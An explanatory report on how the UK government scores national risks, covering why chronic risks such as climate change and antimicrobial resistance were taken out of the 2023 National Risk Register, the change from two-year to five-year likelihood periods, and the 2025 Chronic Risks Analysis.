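# The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis and the Five-Year Horizon in National Risk Assessment

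## How the UK assesses national risks, and why chronic risks were taken out in 2023

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments, produces the NSRA and has published a version of it, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Emergency planners use both documents to decide which disasters to prepare for and how severe to assume they will be.

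The government left the risks it calls "chronic" out of the NSRA it completed in 2022 and the register that followed in August 2023. Its examples were climate change, antimicrobial resistance (infections evolving to survive the drugs used against them), serious and organised crime, and artificial intelligence (AI). It kept "acute" risks, such as floods, explosions and terrorist attacks. The same revision lengthened the period over which officials assess accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. A separate Chronic Risks Analysis followed in July 2025.

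### How a risk gets its score

Each risk in the NSRA has an owner, usually a government department, responsible for assessing it. The owner begins with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form the risk could take, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die (Owen, 2023, *Climate change dropped from government risk register*). Such scenarios give planners an agreed size of disaster to prepare for, not a forecast, and keep officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

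The owner then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once within the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious risks. Owners estimate the likelihood of a storm or a rail crash from data, models and expert judgement. For a terrorist or cyber attack, they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, and combine these into a single percentage.

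Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare (deaths, injuries, evacuations), public behaviour and outrage, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. Each dimension gets a grade from 0 to 5, and officials combine the grades into one overall score. The table gives the bands for likelihood and, as examples of impact, for deaths and economic cost. Likelihood and impact are independent, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, or the reverse.

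| Score | Likelihood: chance within the assessment period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The two scores determine the risk's place on a five-by-five matrix. Both axes are logarithmic, and each likelihood band is roughly five times the one below it. In 2023 a pandemic scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while a civil nuclear accident scored 5 and 1. Officials still use these grades, and the pandemic is in the same cell in HM Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because, as the government explained in 2023, "all risks in the NSRA are relatively low likelihood events", which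 matters a good deal for chronic risks.

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government challenge the owners' figures before they become final. Some groups review a theme, such as cyber risks. Others compare one kind of impact across many risks, and one looks at harm to vulnerable people. Each score also has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

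The finished NSRA is a sample of what could go wrong rather than a full inventory. Officials look for consequences that many scenarios share, such as mass casualties or contaminated ground, and build general capabilities to deal with them. Local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders in an area (there are 38 in England), use the NSRA to write their own risk registers. The 2023 national register covers 89 risks and was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified NSRA.

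### What the two reviews asked for

Chronic risks had never fitted this scheme well. The matrix was designed for events, so under the 2019 method the owner of a continuous risk such as modern slavery had to write the scenario as an increase in the problem over a set period.

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the NSRA, commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review that method. *Building resilience*, the Academy's public report on the review, sets out seven principles. The one on timing asks organisations to revisit each risk according to how sensitive it is to technological and social change, instead of at a standard interval, and to run reviews so that they encourage long-term planning. This principle is more about how often to review risks than how far ahead to look, and it gives no number of years. The Academy also suggested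 that mapping the dependencies between risks could help show how chronic and acute risks interact or make each other worse. It wanted decisions to rest on impact and preparedness, with less weight on likelihood.

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee heard 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the NSRA for its report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year period the NSRA then used. He argued that officials can give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period, and that uncertainty grows as they look further out. But Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, criticised a different part of the method, telling the committee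 that an average of impact scores across many dimensions was not meaningful.

The committee agreed with the critics. It concluded that the two-year period led officials to underrate unlikely risks and chronic ones, and would leave them with outdated assessments of anything that changed fast. It wanted the NSRA to include chronic risks and to look five years ahead, with annual updates. It also asked for an additional assessment looking 15 years ahead for chronic risks, unlikely risks, risks of unpredictable timing and the most significant risks. Its definition of extreme risk included slow changes as well as sudden shocks, and its examples included antimicrobial resistance and the collapse of ice sheets.

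The committee did not separate the effect of a longer assessment period on rare events from its effect on chronic harms. A rare event looks negligible over two years but less so over 15, so a longer period helps planners take it seriously. A chronic harm that is already under way is certain over any period, so lengthening the period does not change its likelihood score. Planners need to know how large the harm will become, which a percentage chance cannot express.

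In March 2022, in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed to assess risks over up to five years where appropriate, but kept malicious risks at two years because they considered the uncertainty beyond that unacceptable. They did not respond to the proposal for a 15-year assessment. Chronic risks, they wrote, would be addressed "separately from acute risks within the NSRA using a tailored methodology". This could have meant that chronic risks would stay in the NSRA with their own method, or that they would go elsewhere. The NSRA that officials finished in autumn 2022 contained no chronic risks.

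Taking chronic risks out of the NSRA went against the committee's advice, though the committee could fairly claim some credit for the five-year period. When the Lords debated its report in January 2023, the minister credited both the committee and the Academy's review with informing the new NSRA. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, interrupted to object that the government did not seem willing to look beyond five years (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

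### What makes a risk chronic

The introduction to the government's 2023 register defines acute risks as discrete events that require an emergency response, and chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. A later chapter gives a fuller definition, in which duration is no longer a condition. Chronic risks pose continuous challenges and "generally, but not always" take longer to become apparent. The chapter distinguishes the two kinds of risk by the response they need. An acute risk may call for an emergency response, whereas the government tends to respond to a chronic risk by changing its strategy, operations or policy.

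On this definition, a chronic risk need not be distant. HM Government estimated that antimicrobial resistance causes about 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and almost 1.3 million worldwide, and that organised crime costs the UK at least £37 billion a year. The UK figures fall in the top bands for deaths and cost. The method fails on likelihood, because both harms are already happening and the likelihood scale is meant to rank events that probably will not happen. This seems a better argument for a separate method than the one the government gave. It also means that extending the assessment period, whether to five years or to 15, would not by itself turn a chronic risk into an acute one.

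Two of the government's examples show why the categories cannot be fully separated. Climate change can make floods and wildfires more frequent and severe. A pandemic could kill more people through secondary bacterial infections if antibiotics no longer worked. The government also recorded that the UK had already warmed by 1.2°C since the pre-industrial period and would warm further by mid-century even if emissions fell fast.

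The government was less definite about AI. The entry began with the opportunities, then mentioned "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about how far the technology would transform society. Elsewhere in the chapter, the government gave two examples of risks: an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. It described the implications of AI as spanning chronic and acute risks. The actions it cited were the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK had offered to host, and a planned central function for monitoring AI risks.

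The government presented all four as examples of chronic risks "previously found" in the register, which is only loosely true. In HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), antimicrobial resistance appeared once on the matrix and organised crime appeared three times, under vulnerabilities, prosperity and commodities. Both were new to the matrix that year and had full entries in the risk summaries. Climate change and AI appeared only in a passage on long-term trends, which the register explicitly did not assess for likelihood or impact. That passage included a few lines on how AI, alongside quantum technologies, might change the economy and the nature of work.

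### Whether climate change was "dropped"

The government said it separated out chronic risks to make the register easier to use for resilience practitioners, the people in public services, charities and businesses who plan for emergencies. It also held that chronic risks needed their own process of identification and management. This makes some sense. Each entry in the register consists of a scenario, its scores and a list of the capabilities needed to respond. A council can use a flood scenario to work out how many people it may have to evacuate and shelter, but it can do little similar planning for a national trend in drug resistance, which calls for changes in prescribing, farming and research.

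However, planners need to know how acute risks are changing, and chronic risks partly determine that. The Cabinet Office had evidence of this need from the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023), which it had commissioned and which came out in the same month as the register. The digest analysed 52 recommendations from four reports on the COVID-19 pandemic and found that one of the main themes was a need for assessment methods that deal better with chronic risks and cascading effects. A separate process could meet that need, provided that its results reached the people who assess floods and pandemics.

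The government had promised such a process in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its security and foreign policy. In August it was still "establishing" the process. The old treatment of chronic risks therefore ended before the new one existed, which made the first complaints more convincing.

The day after the register came out, Owen reported in the trade publication *Civil Service World* that chronic risks had been "dropped" despite the dangers they pose, and called the decision a major shift in the government's approach. Another trade outlet, the Global Government Forum, instead reported of the same register in *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023) that the government had "highlighted" four chronic risks in addition to its analysis of the acute ones.

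For climate change, the word "dropped" misleads. The weather hazards that a warmer climate makes worse all stayed in the register, each with its own scenario and scores:

| Hazard in the 2023 register | Impact score | Likelihood score (over five years) |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal, river and surface water flooding | 4 | 3 (1–5%) |
| High temperatures and heatwaves | 4 | 3 (1–5%) |
| Storms | 3 | 4 (5–25%) |
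| Drought | 3 | 2 (0.2–1%) |
| Wildfire | 2 | 2 (0.2–1%) |

CIR Magazine's *UK government publishes National Risk Register* highlighted the 2023 register's statement that climate change has already altered the risk of some extreme weather in the UK. The register had no scenario for the slow and permanent effects of climate change, such as rising seas, changes in water supply, and altered habitats and growing conditions. But climate change had no score of its own in the 2020 edition either, so the 2023 edition did not remove one.

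The complaint fits antimicrobial resistance and organised crime much better, since each lost a scored assessment. The government still studied both. The National Crime Agency publishes a yearly assessment of organised crime, and a five-year national plan covers antimicrobial resistance. But the separation removed the common scale that let a minister or local planner compare drug-resistant infection with a pandemic or a national power failure. The old matrix made that comparison badly, for the reasons given above, but the government published no replacement for almost two years after August 2023.

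## The move from two years to five for accidents and natural hazards

The five-year period that officials adopted in 2022 applies only to accidents, system failures and natural hazards. The government deliberately kept the two-year period for terrorist and cyber attacks, although these are acute risks too.

HM Government explained the change in 2023 by writing that officials could assess non-malicious risks "with confidence over a longer timeframe". In its 2026 guide, it explained the two-year period for malicious threats by writing that they "can change much more quickly". Both reasons concern what officials can know, not how much warning planners need. Two years' notice may be too little for a fast-changing threat, even though such a threat is hard to forecast.

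### The periods used since 2008

Earlier registers had also used a five-year period. The first, published by HM Government in 2008, covered emergencies that might happen within five years and applied the same period to attacks and hazards. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) and *National Risk Register for Civil Emergencies* (2013) used five years again, as did HM Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015).

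These registers drew on a classified document called the National Risk Assessment. The NSRA began as a different exercise that looked further ahead. According to HM Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials in 2010 took the method of the National Risk Assessment, extended it to 20 years and added overseas risks. Even then, ministers chose their top priorities for the next five years only. The Cabinet Office's *2016 National Risk Assessment* (2016) sets out three horizons: up to six months for contingency plans, up to five years for building general capabilities, and 20 years or more for national security strategy.

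By 2019 the NSRA had replaced the National Risk Assessment as the basis of the register, and the period covered had fallen from five years to two. In *Emergencies*, a written answer she gave as minister for resilience, Nokes (2017) described the register as covering the next five years. In September 2019, no longer a minister, she asked the Cabinet Office how it assessed events for the register. The Cabinet Office replied that the period was two years (reproduced in StreetGuide, *Emergencies*, 2019). HM Government listed the changes since 2017 in the 2020 register, including new likelihood scales, but did not mention the shorter period.

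Under the 2019 method, officials included a risk if it could plausibly happen within two years but scored its likelihood over one year, according to both the 2020 register and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The scoring period therefore went from one year to five for accidents and natural hazards, and from one year to two for malicious risks.

| Document | Period | Presentation of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
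| 2008 register | five years | one diagram showing relative positions |
| 2010 NSRA | 20 years | three tiers of priority |
| 2017 register | five years | separate matrices for hazards and attacks |
| 2020 register | two years for inclusion, one year for the score | one matrix |
| 2023 and 2026 registers | five years for non-malicious risks, two for malicious | one matrix |

For accidents and natural hazards, the 2023 edition partly returned to the practice of 2017. It also resembled the older registers in its treatment of climate change. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2017) treated climate change as a trend that makes emergencies more likely or worse, rather than as an emergency in its own right. The Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended much the same division in its review, with acute risks in the NSRA and chronic ones in a "separate but linked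 process".

The shorter period adopted in 2019 did not exclude rare events, although critics feared that it would lead officials to neglect them. In 2017 a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years to enter the assessment, which is about 1 in 100,000 a year. HM Government's guidance for the two-year method generally required a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year, so the threshold had hardly changed. The change of period instead affected the score a risk received after it entered the assessment.

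### What the period does to a score

If a scenario has the same chance *p* of happening in every year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The term (1 − p)^T is the chance that the event does not happen in *T* years. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 2.0% chance of happening within two years and a 4.9% chance within five. Both fall in the 1% to 5% band, so the flood scores 3 for likelihood over either period. At 2% a year, the chances are 4.0% and 9.6%. Only the first is in that band, so the score depends on the period.

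| Yearly chance | Over two years | Score | Over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3 | 4.9% | 3 |
| 2% | 4.0% | 3 | 9.6% | 4 |
| 4% | 7.8% | 4 | 18.5% | 4 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 4 | 41.0% | 5 |

This change makes the 2020 and 2023 matrices hard to compare. The likelihood bands are the same in both, and each band is about five times the one below it. Officials lengthened the scoring period for hazards by the same factor, so an unchanged hazard would typically move up one column. For example, a hazard with a 3% chance each year would score 3 over one year and 4 over five, because its chance over five years is 14%. Owners also revised their scenarios and data between the two editions, and the 2020 matrix shows averages for groups of risks, so readers cannot tell from the published positions how much of any movement came from the longer period.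 But a rise of one column could well reflect the change of method rather than growing danger.

The mismatch within the 2023 matrix is more serious. HM Government wrote that it used one scale for malicious and non-malicious risks "to allow like-for-like comparison". But if a cyber attack on the electricity network and an accidental failure of the network each had the same 2% chance of happening in any year, the attack would score 3 and the accident would score 4.

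If the yearly chance is constant, the two periods produce different scores for chances of 0.04% to 0.1% a year, 0.2% to 0.5%, 1% to 2.5%, and 5.6% to 13.4%, and the malicious risk gets the lower score in every case. Together, these ranges cover more than half of the span from 0.04% to 13.4% on a logarithmic scale, which the matrix uses.

Officials were once more cautious about comparing attacks with hazards. In 2012 they split the matrix in two because they estimated the likelihood of each differently, according to HM Government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition*. The Cabinet Office still warned in 2017 that the two scales were "not directly comparable". The 2020 edition put all the risks back on one matrix, but it used a one-year period for both attacks and hazards. In this respect, the two were easier to compare on the 2020 matrix than on the one that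 replaced it.

The 2023 matrix assesses malicious risks over two years rather than five, which lowers the likelihood figure for every one of them. This matters even though estimates for attacks are rough. Officials score malicious risks with the help of a yardstick from intelligence work that attaches standard phrases to ranges of probability. It has a single phrase, "remote chance", for everything up to 5%, a range that the likelihood scale divides into three scores. An estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by more than the difference between two years and five, but such errors go in both directions, while the shorter period always lowers the figure. The government could remove most of the problem by publishing a yearly equivalent beside each score.

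### Risks that are rising

The formula assumes an event is equally likely every year, which is reasonable for an earthquake but much less so for a cyber attack. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023), a member of the Lords committee, argued that two-year likelihoods are not enough when a threat may be rising each year. He gave engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks as examples, and wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

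If a hypothetical threat's yearly chance doubles from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the chance of avoiding it for the first two years is 0.99 × 0.98, or 97%. Its two-year likelihood is therefore 3%, for a score of 3. The chance of avoiding it for all five years is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or 72%, so its five-year likelihood is 28%, for a score of 5, the highest. A two-year assessment made today would place the threat two columns lower than a five-year assessment made today.

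The 2023 rule has little effect on the examples Rees chose. Cyber attacks are malicious, so the two-year period still applies to them. An engineered pathogen would come under the five-year period if it escaped from a laboratory by accident, but not if somebody released it on purpose.

A longer period also does not help unless the risk owner forecasts the rise. An owner who looked five years ahead but assumed the chance would stay at 1% a year would get 4.9% and a score of 3, the same score as over two years. In 2008 HM Government said that hazard assessments took account, where possible, of known or probable developments over the five years. Its 2023 account of likelihood scoring mentions data, modelling and expert analysis but gives no rule for handling a trend.

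The government's case for keeping malicious risks at two years is strongest when a risk's owner cannot tell how its likelihood will change. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack might stay at 1% or might double every year. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack is between 4.9% and 28%, and the score could be 3, 4 or 5. Over two years, it is between 2% and 3%, and the score is 3 in either case. The two-year score is more dependable because it leaves out the later years, when the two possibilities differ most, but those are the years a planner would most want to know about.

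Despite this uncertainty, until 2017 officials considered attackers' capability "as far as possible, over the next five years". In that year's register, they graded attacks by relative plausibility, from low to high, without giving a percentage. They could do something similar now by keeping the two-year score and adding a judgement about how the threat is likely to change.

### Planning and updating

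For a steady risk, assessing likelihood over five years instead of two adds no information, since a 1% yearly chance is the same in both cases, but it can change how planners respond. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that short periods may discourage long-term work to reduce a risk, and may leave too little time to build the capabilities needed. For flood defences, the 2017 register describes a six-year programme of 1,500 schemes in England, costing £2.5 billion, and a ten-year programme in Scotland. A two-year likelihood is almost no help in judging the value of a scheme that will take six years to finish. A five-year likelihood is more useful, though it still covers much less time than a flood wall lasts.

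Looking further ahead has drawbacks. The Academy warned that when the period is too long, it can become unclear who is responsible for acting. The likelihood scale also becomes less useful. Over 15 years, the period the Lords committee wanted for an additional assessment, every risk with a yearly chance above 1.9% would fall in the top band, so the matrix would not distinguish a 2% yearly risk from a 20% one. An assessment over such a long period would need a different scale or no likelihood score.

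The government has looked further ahead in other work. In its 2022 reply to the committee, the Cabinet Office said the Government Office for Science would study how trends such as population ageing and climate change might alter the risks in the NSRA or create new ones. The 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis includes an exercise looking 20 years ahead. Neither changes the period used to score risks in the register.

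Frequent updating is the other possible remedy for a short period. If officials reassessed the invented threat every year, always looking two years ahead, they would get these results:

| Assessment at the start of | Chance over the next two years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| year 1 | 3.0% | 3 |
| year 2 | 5.9% | 4 |
| year 3 | 11.7% | 4 |
| year 4 | 22.7% | 4 |

The score rises after a year, which is soon enough for quick measures such as training staff or fixing software, but too late for a project that takes five years. Frequent updating can therefore make up for a short assessment period only where the response is quick. It also adds work for local resilience forums, which the Academy found could struggle to keep up with changes.

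The government updated its risk assessment less often as the period it covered shortened. The Cabinet Office carried out the National Risk Assessment every year in 2010, but only every two years by 2017. Officials produced an NSRA in 2019 and did not finish the next full one until autumn 2022, about a year after the two years covered by the 2019 assessment had ended. The 2020 edition of the published register came out 39 months after the 2017 edition, and the 2023 edition followed 32 months later.

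The Academy argued against a fixed interval because flood risk changes more slowly than a two-year cycle and cyber risk changes much faster. It also wanted the government to reassess a risk after any near miss or major event. The government has since moved in this direction. It published new editions of the register in 2025 and 2026, and in the 2026 guide HM Government describes assessment as a "dynamic process", with updates to the register "at appropriate intervals". This lets officials reassess cyber attacks more often than earthquakes. But the guide does not set a maximum interval, even for malicious risks, whose two-year scores go out of date soonest.

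## What the 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis contains and how it is used

In July 2025 the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and long-term trends, published the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA). It is the public version of a classified document. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* names 26 risks under seven themes:

| Theme | Chronic risks |
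|---|---|
| Security | terrorism; serious and organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
| Technology and cyber security | cyber threats; end-to-end encryption; reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies; AI |
| Geopolitical | challenges to international institutions; state threats |
| Environmental | climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical minerals; pollution |
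| Societal | demographic change; disproportionate impact on vulnerable people; disinformation and misinformation |
| Biosecurity | antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases; foodborne diseases; plant pests; engineering biology; use of human biological data |
| Economic | reliance on global supply chains; emerging financial systems; skills shortages |

All four of the government's 2023 examples are on the list. So are several subjects that the National Risk Register also covers, because a subject can have both a chronic and an acute form. Among animal diseases, for example, a persistent burden like bovine tuberculosis, which costs the government about £70 million a year, belongs in the CRA, while an outbreak like that of foot and mouth in 2001, which cost more than £8 billion, belongs in the register.

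Only 25 of the 26 risks have an entry. The exception is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Officials called it a rapidly evolving risk with wide implications for national security and public safety, and held the assessment back as "under review". Encryption still appears in the document's last diagram, among the risks that may affect vulnerable groups.

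### How officials made the assessments

The government wrote that it used a new method because the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional assessments of probability and impact less effective. "Enduring" refers to the problem described earlier, that a likelihood score is not useful for a harm already under way. "Systemic" presumably refers to harm caused through other risks, which a single scenario would capture only in part.

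These are good reasons to drop the likelihood score but weaker reasons to drop the impact score. Officials could have used the register's existing bands to grade the deaths and costs that each chronic risk causes in a typical year. The grades would have needed a clear label, because a yearly toll differs from the toll of a single disaster, but they would have restored part of the comparison that ministers lost in 2023.

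Officials chose the risks by consulting departments and outside experts. They then gathered evidence from published research and revised it after academics and other officials from across government challenged it. The Chronic Risks Analysis uses this evidence to describe the current state of each risk.

Officials used existing government scenarios for the forward-looking parts of each assessment, and held workshops to generate ideas where there were none. They took their techniques from the Futures Toolkit, a guide to long-term thinking from the Government Office for Science. The scenarios are possibilities for planners to consider, and the government stressed that they are not predictions.

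In the final step, impact mapping, officials identified the chronic and acute risks most likely to affect each other. They used the results to write combined scenarios that policymakers could test their plans against.

### The entries on climate change and antimicrobial resistance

Each entry runs to four or five pages and follows much the same order. The table condenses two of them.

| Part of the entry | Climate change | Antimicrobial resistance |
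|---|---|---|
| Current evidence | 1.3°C of global warming since pre-industrial times; sea level up about 21 cm since 1900; 5.5 million UK homes and businesses at risk of flooding | about 1.3 million deaths worldwide in 2019; nearly 58,000 severe resistant infections in England in 2022 |
| Vulnerabilities | older people, children and people on low incomes; farms and fisheries; cities with little green space | babies, older people and people with weak immune systems; hospitals; farms |
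| Mitigations | net zero emissions by 2050; £5.2 billion for flood defences | a five-year national plan; grants to poorer countries |
| Short-term futures | more deaths from heat; droughts and wildfires; people staying at home for safety | treatments failing in animals; further cuts in veterinary use becoming harder |
| Longer-term futures | rising seas disrupting ports and food imports; data centres overheating | growth in global use of antimicrobials stopping, or routine operations becoming more dangerous |
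| Linked acute risks | flooding; heatwaves; humanitarian crises overseas | outbreaks of infectious disease in people and animals; heatwaves |

The entries are a good introduction for a planner who knows little about a subject, but the evidence is uneven. The climate entry says that 5.5 million homes and businesses in the UK are at risk of flooding. The Resilience Action Plan, which the government published alongside the CRA, gives 6.3 million properties in England alone, from a newer Environment Agency assessment. The entry on antimicrobial resistance cites estimates that the worldwide cost could reach $100 trillion by 2050 but, unlike the 2023 register, has no figure for deaths in the UK.

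Neither entry has a likelihood, an impact score or a place in a ranking. The sections on the future describe what "may" or "could" happen, without giving probabilities or defining when the short term ends. In the antimicrobial resistance entry, growth in global antimicrobial use could stop, as it has in the UK, or resistance could rise so fast that hip replacements and caesarean sections become more dangerous. The entry does not indicate which is more likely, although a hospital would plan very differently for each.

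The entries do not name a department or minister responsible for each risk, although every risk in the NSRA has an owner. They repeat some existing targets, such as net zero by 2050, but set no new ones. The government warned that the mitigations it listed "may not represent current government policy". These omissions matter more for a subject such as the dominance of global technology companies, where it is harder to tell who should answer for the risk if it grows, than for climate change, which has its own law, or antimicrobial resistance, which has a national plan.

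### What the network of links can show

The CRA comes closest to ranking the risks in its analysis of how they connect. Officials counted each risk's direct effects on other risks and on vulnerabilities, and the effects of those on it.

Challenges to international institutions had the most outgoing links. The government says this is because poor international coordination makes it harder to deal with climate change, pollution, terrorism, organised crime and new technologies. It did not publish the number of links, which must be above 19 because the dominance of global technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities and ranks lower.

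State threats, meaning hostile acts by other countries, have the most links in total. Eleven of these links are effects on acute risks, including biological and conventional military attacks on the UK. Terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. Terrorism, organised crime and the impact on vulnerable people are affected by the most chronic risks.

In mathematical terms, the number of outgoing links from risk *i* is

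C(i) = Σ a(i, j)

where a(i, j) is 1 if risk *i* directly affects item *j* and 0 if it does not. A measure of influence would replace each 1 with a weight for the size of the effect. Suppose one risk adds £10 million a year to the cost of each of ten others, and another adds £500 million a year to each of two. The risk with ten links adds £100 million in total and the risk with two adds £1 billion. An unweighted count would put them in the wrong order.

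The counts also depend on how officials divide up the subject. The register has separate entries for several kinds of military and terrorist attack, but only one for heatwaves. If the Cabinet Office merged some of the attack entries, state threats would lose links without becoming less dangerous. Counting direct links also leaves out indirect effects. A risk that affects only one other risk could matter a great deal if that one affects ten more.

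The absence of links between risks may be more informative than a large number of them. Only two chronic risks affect the dominance of global technology companies, and only two affect competition for critical minerals. That competition itself affects 14 risks and vulnerabilities. The government concluded that progress on other risks would do little for either problem, and that each needs its own measures. If the experts who drew the map were right about the absent links, those links have no effect, however strength is measured. But the conclusion also assumes that the two links that do exist in each case are weak.

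The link counts alone do not justify the government's choice of international institutions as a key risk to tackle. Many links show that success would help in many places, but not how much it would help or whether the UK could achieve it, and no single country has much control over international institutions. It is safer to use the counts to decide which departments need to work together.

Outsiders cannot check the totals because the government published only a section of the full map. The diagram in the state threats entry shows eight connections, all with other chronic risks, and none of the 11 links to acute risks that put state threats at the top.

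### A planning exercise for organisations

The CRA also sets out a five-step exercise for businesses, charities and public bodies that want to test their own plans. The government advises them to bring together a mixed group of experts, spread the work over several sessions and repeat it with different combinations of risks.

1. The group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, so that members do not simply choose the ones they already worry about.
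2. It writes short scenarios in which these risks combine, and keeps the most challenging one. The government's example combines cyber threats, AI and skills shortages. Criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves.
3. It works out how the scenario might develop from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. Direct consequences go in a ring for years two to three, their consequences in a ring for years three to five, and a further set in a ring for years five to 20.
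4. It lists possible responses under five headings: what to change now to reduce the impact, what to change to cope with it, what to take advantage of, what to continue and what to close down.
5. It chooses its top three responses, considers their cost and how to measure success, and tests them with the people they would affect.

A hospital, for example, might combine antimicrobial resistance with skills shortages and global supply chains. In the first ring, patients with resistant infections stay longer and beds run short. In the second, the hospital postpones routine surgery. By the third, it may need more isolation rooms, which it would have to start planning well before a five-year likelihood score changed.

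The exercise covers a much longer period than the register does, and avoids false precision. But unlike the register, it gives organisations no common scenario. If a council, a hospital and a fire service in the same area each ran the exercise separately, they could prepare for three different futures. A local resilience forum could solve this by running the exercise once for all its members.

### How the analysis feeds into the register

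In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) presented the CRA as a way to intervene before risks turn into emergencies. The plan gave an example of a long chain of risks, in which competition for critical minerals could lead to regional conflict and so raise the chance of an attack on a UK partner outside NATO. The government also promised guidance on using the CRA in local risk assessments.

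A year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reported on progress. Its one paragraph on the CRA recommends reading it with the NSRA and the register but mentions no decision that the CRA had changed. The plan's list of progress on assessing risk does not include the promised local guidance. It does include a separate government assessment of biodiversity loss and national security, which led to a three-year research programme on indicators and early warnings. Adding such indicators to the CRA would make it more useful, because officials could then show whether a chronic risk is getting worse.

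The most important change came in July 2026, when HM Government wrote in the guide to the new register that risk owners "must also evidence" how chronic risks appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. They must do this at every update of the NSRA and the register. The CRA has no named owners, so the rule gives this work to people who already have to keep an assessment up to date. It also meets much of the need that the Emergency Planning College identified in 2023, since the owner of the flood risk, for example, now has to explain how climate change affects floods.

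The rule may have little effect on the scores. According to the 2026 guide, climate change could raise the number of properties at risk of flooding in England from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050. That is a 27% increase over about 25 years, or roughly 5% every five years. If the yearly chance of a flood scenario grew at the same pace, it might rise from 0.5% to 0.525% in five years. The five-year likelihood would then rise from 2.5% to 2.6%, and the score would stay at 3.

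The likelihood bands are so wide that even a serious long-term trend can take decades to move a risk up one band. Flooding and heatwaves have the same scores on the 2026 matrix as they had in 2023. A risk's owner can still reflect a trend by making the worst-case scenario more severe, or by explaining it in the text. The guide does not say which to do, or how much evidence is enough.

As worded, the rule also covers effects in only one direction. The CRA notes that disasters can force people into places with poor sanitation, where resistant infections spread. An acute event can therefore make a chronic risk worse, but the rule does not require owners to report this.

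The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has taken a more direct approach by assessing a chronic risk, antimicrobial resistance, together with the emergencies it worsens. In its published assessment of health risks over the next five years, antimicrobial resistance is a key driver of how badly several of those risks will affect the UK.

The value of the 2026 rule will also depend on how up to date the CRA is. The government reassesses parts of the NSRA several times a year, but it described the CRA as a "snapshot in time". Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, said in the foreword that the government planned to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. By then, risk owners could be relying on evidence that was already a year or two old when the first edition came out.

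### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the Lords committee

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. The report criticised the government for relying on a single influenza scenario. It recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, and that they consider both long-term and short-term risks and how the two interact.

The UK Government listed the CRA among the publications accompanying its update on carrying out the recommendations. The CRA partly meets the request on long-term risks but does not change the NSRA's use of a single worst-case scenario. In 2026 the Cabinet Office accepted that the pandemic scenario used before Covid-19 was for influenza, and said that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. It was also reviewing the NSRA's method to consider multiple scenarios for each risk, and expected to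 make changes from 2027.

In November 2026, a second Lords inquiry, the National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), was harsher and called the government complacent. It judged the government's resilience plans largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time, not with several that happen together or set each other off. Impact mapping should help with this kind of problem, so the criticism suggests that the government's understanding of how risks connect is not yet reflected in its emergency plans.

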